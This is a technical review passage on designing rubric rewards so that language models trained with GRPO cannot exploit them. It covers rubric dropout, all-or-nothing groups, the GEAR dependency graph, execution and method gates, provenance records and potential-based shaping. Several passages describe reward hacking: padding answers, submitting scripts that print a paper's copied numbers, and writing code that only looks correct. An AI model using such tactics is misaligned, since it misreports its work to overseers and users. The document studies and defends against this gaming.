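In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit without improving the judge or rewriting the criteria. At each update, their method ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria for a question. All the attempts in a GRPO group are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A habit that satisfies one generic criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, then earns credit only some of the time.

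Let f be the fraction of criteria hidden, and let dₖ be the difference between an attempt's mark on criterion k and the group's average mark on it. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, hiding criteria at random multiplies an attempt's expected advantage by 1 − f and adds noise with variance

f(1 − f) × (w₁²d₁² + w₂²d₂² + … + wₙ²dₙ²)

The noise is greatest when an attempt leads because of one heavily weighted criterion. Such an attempt is strongly reinforced on some updates and not at all on others, while an attempt with a small lead on many criteria is reinforced more steadily. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as a proven explanation.

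GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 models' outputs during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, scored the models on separate benchmarks. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Subject | Criteria hidden | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
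| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the score fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 points without dropout. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's score keeps rising and the stronger judge costs at least 20 times as much per token.

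The gains in medicine are also less certain than they look. For the 4-billion-parameter model, hiding half the criteria appeared to raise the late average from 23.2% to 26.2%, but a second run with the same settings averaged 23.1%. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing, although it comes from a single run.

A rubric often has several criteria that say nearly the same thing, so hiding one may change little. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried hiding similar criteria together, which added 0.8 to 2.8 points in their main comparisons. For replication, random hiding could cut costs if the judge grades each leaf in a separate call, but few leaves cover results. If a paper's rubric had only one results leaf, hiding half the leaves at random would drop results from the reward on half the updates.

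### Adding up criteria, and changing their weights

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the gap between scores and quality to the weighted sum, in which minor points can make up for a missing essential one. Before any training, it measured how edits to medical answers changed the reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

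After Qwen3-4B was trained on this kind of reward, its coverage of HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6% to 32.1%. But its performance on physicians' separate criteria for whether the answer was appropriate for the patient fell from 54.1% to 26.0%. Halving the length limit barely helped.

The proposed alternative, a protocol-level rubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where to send the patient, and gives credit for a group only when the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. This raised appropriateness to 36.8% and coverage to 35.0%. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them gave 34.9% for appropriateness, so how marks are added up does matter. But grouping alone recovered only about a third of the loss, and even the full method left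 the model far below where it started. The method also doesn't address false credit propagation between groups, in which a later step earns credit although an earlier step it depends on, in a different group, has failed.

Changing the weights alone had little effect in these experiments. A reweighted medical rubric left appropriateness at 25.3%. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their criteria, the HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. Yang and colleagues tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which attempts in a group differ most, and it scored 1.2 points below ordinary training. Such small effects are plausible if the attempts in most groups differ mainly on easy criteria, as in the earlier GRPO example where no attempt matched the result.

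### Research plans that experts preferred

The best evidence for training on rubrics comes from research planning. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B to write a plan for a given research goal. They had a language model extract 6,872 goals from machine-learning papers, with ten criteria for each. A frozen copy of the original Qwen model graded the plans using the rubric and a reference solution, which made grading easier than planning.

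Two features of the reward discouraged padding. A criterion counted only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, including being specific, having no overlooked flaws and avoiding unnecessary cost. A plan longer than 750 words lost a full point, which was the most it could earn from the criteria.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals, with three experts assessing each pair. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and gave its plans an average rating of 7.9 out of 10, against 7.3 for the original's. When all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan 31 times and the original's twice. The experts also considered 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan.

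| Question to the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which investigation is more thorough and robust? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to execute? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less unnecessary complexity? | 36.4% |

The trained model's plans were more complete but harder to carry out, a trade-off similar to the one in the medical answers. Here the experts thought the trade-off was worthwhile. But nobody carried out the plans, so the 73.4% is a prediction about outcomes. An agent with an hour of computing time might do better with a simpler plan that it can finish.

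Goel and colleagues also stopped training before the scores had diverged far. After about 120 updates, the score from the model's own frozen copy kept rising, but the score from a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4, began to diverge from it, and later plans included more superfluous detail. The experts saw plans from update 100, whereas the medical comparison that favoured the original model used the final version. Early stopping may therefore explain some of the difference between the two studies, along with the length limit and the different task.

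In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the rubrics for this kind of training. If a criterion only restates part of the question, a model can earn credit by paraphrasing the question. They wrote each question from a paper's goal and background, and selected the criteria using a reference answer based on the paper's method and experiments. By their measure, a reader could infer only 3.7% of the criteria from the question, compared with 31.3% in Goel and colleagues' machine-learning test set. Not all such criteria are faults, since a plan should respect the constraints in the question. In replication, the agent has the paper, so it can often read what a leaf requires, and the difficulty is in doing it.

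Wang and colleagues used each rubric twice, first training the model to imitate a copy of itself that could see the rubric, then training it with GRPO on rubric scores. This raised Qwen3-8B's average over five benchmarks from 33.7% to 38.6%, while either stage alone added about two points. In a separate comparison of plans from three versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a language model chose the plan from the version trained on PaperGym 58.1% of the time, the plan from the version trained on another set of science rubrics 28.2% of the time, and the untrained model's plan 13.7% of the time.

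These results favour rubric training, but they depend heavily on automated judgement. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote PaperGym's criteria, measured how many a reader could infer from the question, and graded the five benchmarks. An expert comparison like the one for Goel and colleagues' plans would show whether researchers also prefer the output of models trained on PaperGym.

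## Making credit depend on other requirements

A weighted average gives credit for each leaf separately, whether or not the work that leaf depends on succeeded. Making credit depend on that work requires a record of which leaves depend on which, but Starace and colleagues recorded only the order of the requirements under each parent.

The order alone is too crude a rule. In the toy rubric, claim A comes before claim B. If B depended on everything listed before it, an agent that skipped A and replicated B completely would score 0 instead of 0.33, even though the two experiments may be unrelated.

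### Two gates on the toy rubric

An execution gate gives credit for code only if the code runs. The attempt that scored 0.70 had code for both claims but ran only A's experiment. With an execution gate, it loses the 0.167 for B's code and scores 0.53. The clean replay in PaperBenchX has a similar effect.

A method gate withholds credit for a result unless the agent implemented the right method and ran it. Suppose an agent skips the experiments and submits a script that prints the paper's numbers for both claims. If the judge accepts the numbers, the attempt earns 0.133 + 0.067 = 0.20 without the gate and nothing with it.

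| Attempt | No gate | Execution gate | Method gate | Both gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the code, only A run, no results | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Copied numbers only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| All the code, nothing run, copied numbers | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Claim A replicated, claim B ignored | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A method gate has to check execution as well as code. If it checked only that the code looked correct, the third attempt would keep its score of 0.70 and rank above an honest replication of claim A.

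*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Yuan, Mang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in mathematics, where models often reach the correct answer through unsound reasoning. A reward for the answer alone therefore overestimates how well they reason.

### False credit propagation

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term false credit propagation, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also uses. It occurs when a criterion raises or lowers the score even though the condition that makes it relevant is missing. This can happen even when the judge is right about every criterion. For example, an answer may use evidence, but that should count for less if its facts are wrong. A penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply mainly to answers that give medical advice.

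Lv and colleagues propose a method called GEAR, which adds a dependency graph to the rubric. A language model draws the graph once, before training, with arrows from each prerequisite to the criteria that depend on it. Every arrow has a retention factor, λ, which is the share of its credit that a criterion keeps if the prerequisite fails. The factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the prerequisite decides whether the criterion applies at all. If the judge gives a criterion the score p, its adjusted score is

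q = p × [q₁ + (1 − q₁)λ₁] × [q₂ + (1 − q₂)λ₂] × …

where q₁, q₂ and so on are the adjusted scores of its prerequisites. The reward is then the usual weighted sum, with adjusted scores in place of the judge's.

Suppose a results leaf passes (p = 1) and its only prerequisite is a strong one, that the code is correct. If the code fails, the result keeps 0.2 of its credit. If the judge is unsure and gives the code 0.7, the result keeps 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 of its credit. If every factor is 1, GEAR is an ordinary weighted sum. A factor of 0 with pass-or-fail marks makes that prerequisite a hard gate, like the two in the table above.

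Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on medical, writing and legal tasks, changing only how the marks were combined. These are the average scores over the three benchmarks, from a larger judge than the one used in training:

| Model | Weighted sum | Hard gates | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than no gates. Lv and colleagues suggest that hard gates remove deserved credit when the judge makes mistakes. In 300 human-labelled cases, GEAR kept 65% of the credit that should have counted, while hard gates kept 23%.

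The arrows also have to be the right ones. On the medical benchmark, Qwen scored 62.9 with the real graph, 56.7 with a weighted sum and 55.8 with a graph that had randomly shuffled arrows. Two people checked 180 of the arrows and judged 91.7% to be valid, but nobody measured how many arrows were missing.

A simpler option is to write the condition into each criterion and keep the weighted sum. This averaged 70.2 across the two models, compared with 66.5 for the original criteria and 73.3 for GEAR, so it achieved a little over half of GEAR's gain. It wouldn't work for PaperBench's results leaves as they stand, because the judge grades them without seeing the source code.

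GEAR has not been tried on replication, where drawing the graph would be much harder. The medical rubrics have about 11 criteria each, so there are roughly 120 possible arrows between them. A PaperBench rubric with 361 leaves has about 130,000. Most could be ruled out quickly, since a leaf about one experiment rarely depends on a leaf about another, but someone would still have to check the rest.

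### Gates in other agent benchmarks

Two benchmarks for other kinds of agent already build dependencies into their scores. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, test browser agents on tasks that span several websites, such as choosing a laptop by comparing specifications, stock and reviews. A language model writes a rubric tree for each task and labels some of the nodes critical. The score of a parent is

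- 0, if any critical child scores less than 1;
- the average of the non-critical children, if every critical child scores 1;
- 1, if every critical child scores 1 and there are no others.

A critical requirement with non-critical siblings therefore earns no credit itself, and meeting it only allows the others to earn credit. If the execution leaves in the toy rubric were critical and the other weights stayed the same, the attempt that scored 0.70 would get 5/7 of the marks for claim A and none for claim B, or 0.48 in total. This is less than the 0.53 under an execution gate because running A's experiment no longer earns marks.

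Partial scores can still be far above the rate of complete success. Comet, a commercial browser agent, had an average partial completion score of 48.0% but fully completed only 6.0% of the tasks. Manus averaged 23.0% and completed 8.0%. A failed critical node sets its parent's score to zero, but if the parent isn't critical, the agent can still earn credit from the parent's sibling branches.

*SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) has coding agents build business web applications from scratch. Its 30 tasks have 5,370 checks, linked by 6,167 dependencies. Programs run most checks as a chain of steps, such as logging in and sending a request. Chains that test things like access permissions are all-or-nothing, because a single hole makes the protection ineffective. Others give weighted credit for each step, for example creating, editing and deleting a record. A language model judges only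 what a program can't, such as whether the page layout is reasonable.

A replication rubric could make the same distinction. The requirement that the reported numbers come from the experiment should probably be graded all-or-nothing, while an agent that ran the experiment on four of five datasets deserves most of the credit.

When a prerequisite fails, SaaSBench marks the checks that depend on it as skipped instead of failed. Skipped checks still don't count as passed, but a reader can see that they weren't tested. Most attempts broke down early, so counting every later check as a failure would have made the agents look bad at things they never got to try. Ren and colleagues examined 480 parts of the applications built by two agents, and in 63.5% of cases the software never ran stably.

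Before using a test suite, Ren and colleagues also required the original software to pass it, which should catch a gate that blocks correct work. This check would be harder for PaperBench because the papers' original code is often incomplete or contains bugs. It would be possible for PRBench because physicists first reproduced each of its papers.

### Tying a result to the run that produced it

A method gate needs evidence that a number came from the right experiment. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, from July 2026, describes a workflow that makes the agent collect this evidence as it works. For each target, such as a figure or a reported error, the agent has to provide:

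- a run record, with the command, whether it succeeded and digital fingerprints of the files it produced;
- a provenance record, which links the output to the code, the settings, the random seed and the passages in the paper that justify the method;
- a comparison with the paper, using a rule that the agent wrote down beforehand;
- an entry in the final report.

A separate program counts the target as matched only if all of these are present. It also rejects any output identical to a figure supplied with the paper. The fingerprints show whether anyone changed the code after the run.

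These records could supply the links that PaperBench's rubrics lack. A judge could trace a result back to the code and run that produced it, then check whether the leaves grading them had passed. No one would need to draw a complete graph in advance.

The records aren't proof, though. An altered copy of a figure has a new fingerprint, and the agent writes its own explanation of its method. The program checks that the explanation exists and matches the files, but not whether the code implements the paper's method.

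Knowing where a number came from also doesn't show that it is close enough. The researchers later checked 39 of the reproduced numbers against fixed thresholds based on the accuracy reported in the papers. Two fell outside their thresholds, one with an error of 4.8% against a threshold of 1% and the other with an error of 16.4% against 10%. The workflow had counted both as matched because they satisfied the agent's own rules.

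### What gates cost

With gates, a single mistake by the judge can remove all the credit for a branch. Suppose an agent replicates both claims perfectly, but the judge wrongly fails the execution leaf for claim A. The score drops from 1.00 to 0.80 without gates, but to 0.33 with both gates, because the agent also loses the marks for A's code and result.

Each added prerequisite raises the risk that a grading mistake will block credit for a correct result. On JudgeEval, o3-mini wrongly failed about 17% of the leaves that the human graders had passed. If a result depended on five other leaves and the mistakes were independent, all five would pass only about 39% of the time (0.83⁵), even in a perfect replication. Hard gates are therefore safest when a program can check the condition, such as whether the script finished or created a certain file.

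This may also explain why hard gates lowered scores for Lv and colleagues while all-or-nothing groups helped in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. There, the judge read all the criteria in a group together and gave one verdict, so errors from separate verdicts couldn't multiply. The two studies also used different tasks and measures, so this is only a guess.

Gates also bring back the sparse rewards that partial credit was meant to avoid. The four toy attempts used earlier to explain GRPO scored 0.70, 0.50, 0.33 and 0. With an execution gate, they score 0.53, 0, 0 and 0, so an agent that wrote all the code gets the same reward as one that wrote nothing. Without the best attempt, every reward in the group would be 0 and there would be no update. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged every criterion into one all-or-nothing score, about two thirds of the GRPO groups had identical rewards.

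Even when the rewards differ, a strict gate gives the agent little reason to improve at the early steps. Suppose an agent gets A's code right 80% of the time, runs the experiment 50% of the time and matches the result 5% of the time, all independently. The table shows how much its expected score rises if one of those probabilities increases by ten percentage points.

| Step that improves | Ordinary weights | Credit for A only if all three leaves pass |
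|---|---|---|
| Running the experiment | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| Matching the result | 0.013 | 0.027 |

The strict rule doubles the credit for matching the result but gives almost none for learning to run the experiment, which has to come first.

A softer gate avoids some of this. If unexecuted code keeps 20% of its credit, the four attempts score 0.57, 0.10, 0.07 and 0, and stay in the right order. In GRPO, the soft gate also changes the advantage of the attempt with all the code but no runs from +0.45 to −0.37, so training makes that attempt less likely instead of more likely.

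But this works only if at least one attempt in the group runs something. If none does, the soft gate shrinks every score by the same factor, so GRPO pushes the agent towards unexecuted code as strongly as it would without a gate. That may be acceptable early in training, when the agent still has to learn to write the code, but it is a problem if the agent never gets past that stage.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides some evidence that partial credit does no harm. Giving each group of criteria one of four levels of credit worked about as well as all-or-nothing marks (36.3% against 36.8% for appropriateness, with nearly identical coverage).

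### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Reinforcement learning has an older method for rewarding progress, called potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. The designer gives every state of the task a potential, Φ, which can be any number but usually reflects how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

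F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent gains by moving to a more promising state and loses about as much by moving back.

To see why this is safe, take γ = 1 and add up the extra rewards over an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

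The intermediate terms cancel. All attempts at a task start from the same state, so they share the same Φ(s₀). If the potential is also zero wherever an attempt ends, every attempt gets the same total bonus, and the best behaviour without the bonus is still the best with it. (With γ below 1, the terms also cancel once the later rewards are discounted.) Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse behaviour optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

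This guarantee doesn't cover rubric credit, because the agent keeps the credit when the attempt ends. In this example, the real goal is to match results, and the marks for code and execution are the potential. The table compares the 0.70 attempt with one that replicates claim A and ignores claim B.

| | All the code, only A run | Claim A replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | +0.50 | +0.33 |
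| Running A's experiment | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Matching A's result | 0 | +0.13 |
| **Total if the agent keeps all the credit** | **0.70** | **0.67** |
| Code and execution credit taken back at the end | −0.70 | −0.53 |
| **Total with potential-based shaping** | **0** | **0.13** |

When the agent keeps the credit, the attempt that replicated nothing scores higher. A complete replication would get the highest score under either rule, so the best behaviour changes only when the agent lacks the time or ability to do everything, which is usually the case on replication tasks.

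Gates don't restore the guarantee. An execution gate ranks these two attempts correctly, with scores of 0.53 and 0.67. But an agent that wrote and ran both experiments without matching either result would score 0.80, higher than both attempts.

Potential-based shaping isn't much use with ordinary GRPO, however, because GRPO uses only the total reward for each attempt. Once the credit has been taken back, every attempt that matched no results has the same total, and the agent learns nothing from a group of such attempts. Shaping can help only if the training method rewards individual steps as they happen. Faraday's turn-level credit doesn't do this because it spreads a single final advantage over the turns.

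A more practical compromise is to let the agent keep the credit but make it small, as Yang and colleagues did on Kaggle tasks. In the toy rubric, an agent that replicates only claim B scores 0.33. For that score always to beat an attempt that matches no results, code and execution together would have to carry less than a third of the weight, instead of the current 80%. With ten equally important claims, they would have to carry less than a tenth. When no attempt in a group matched a result, the agent would still learn to write code, including code that only looks right.
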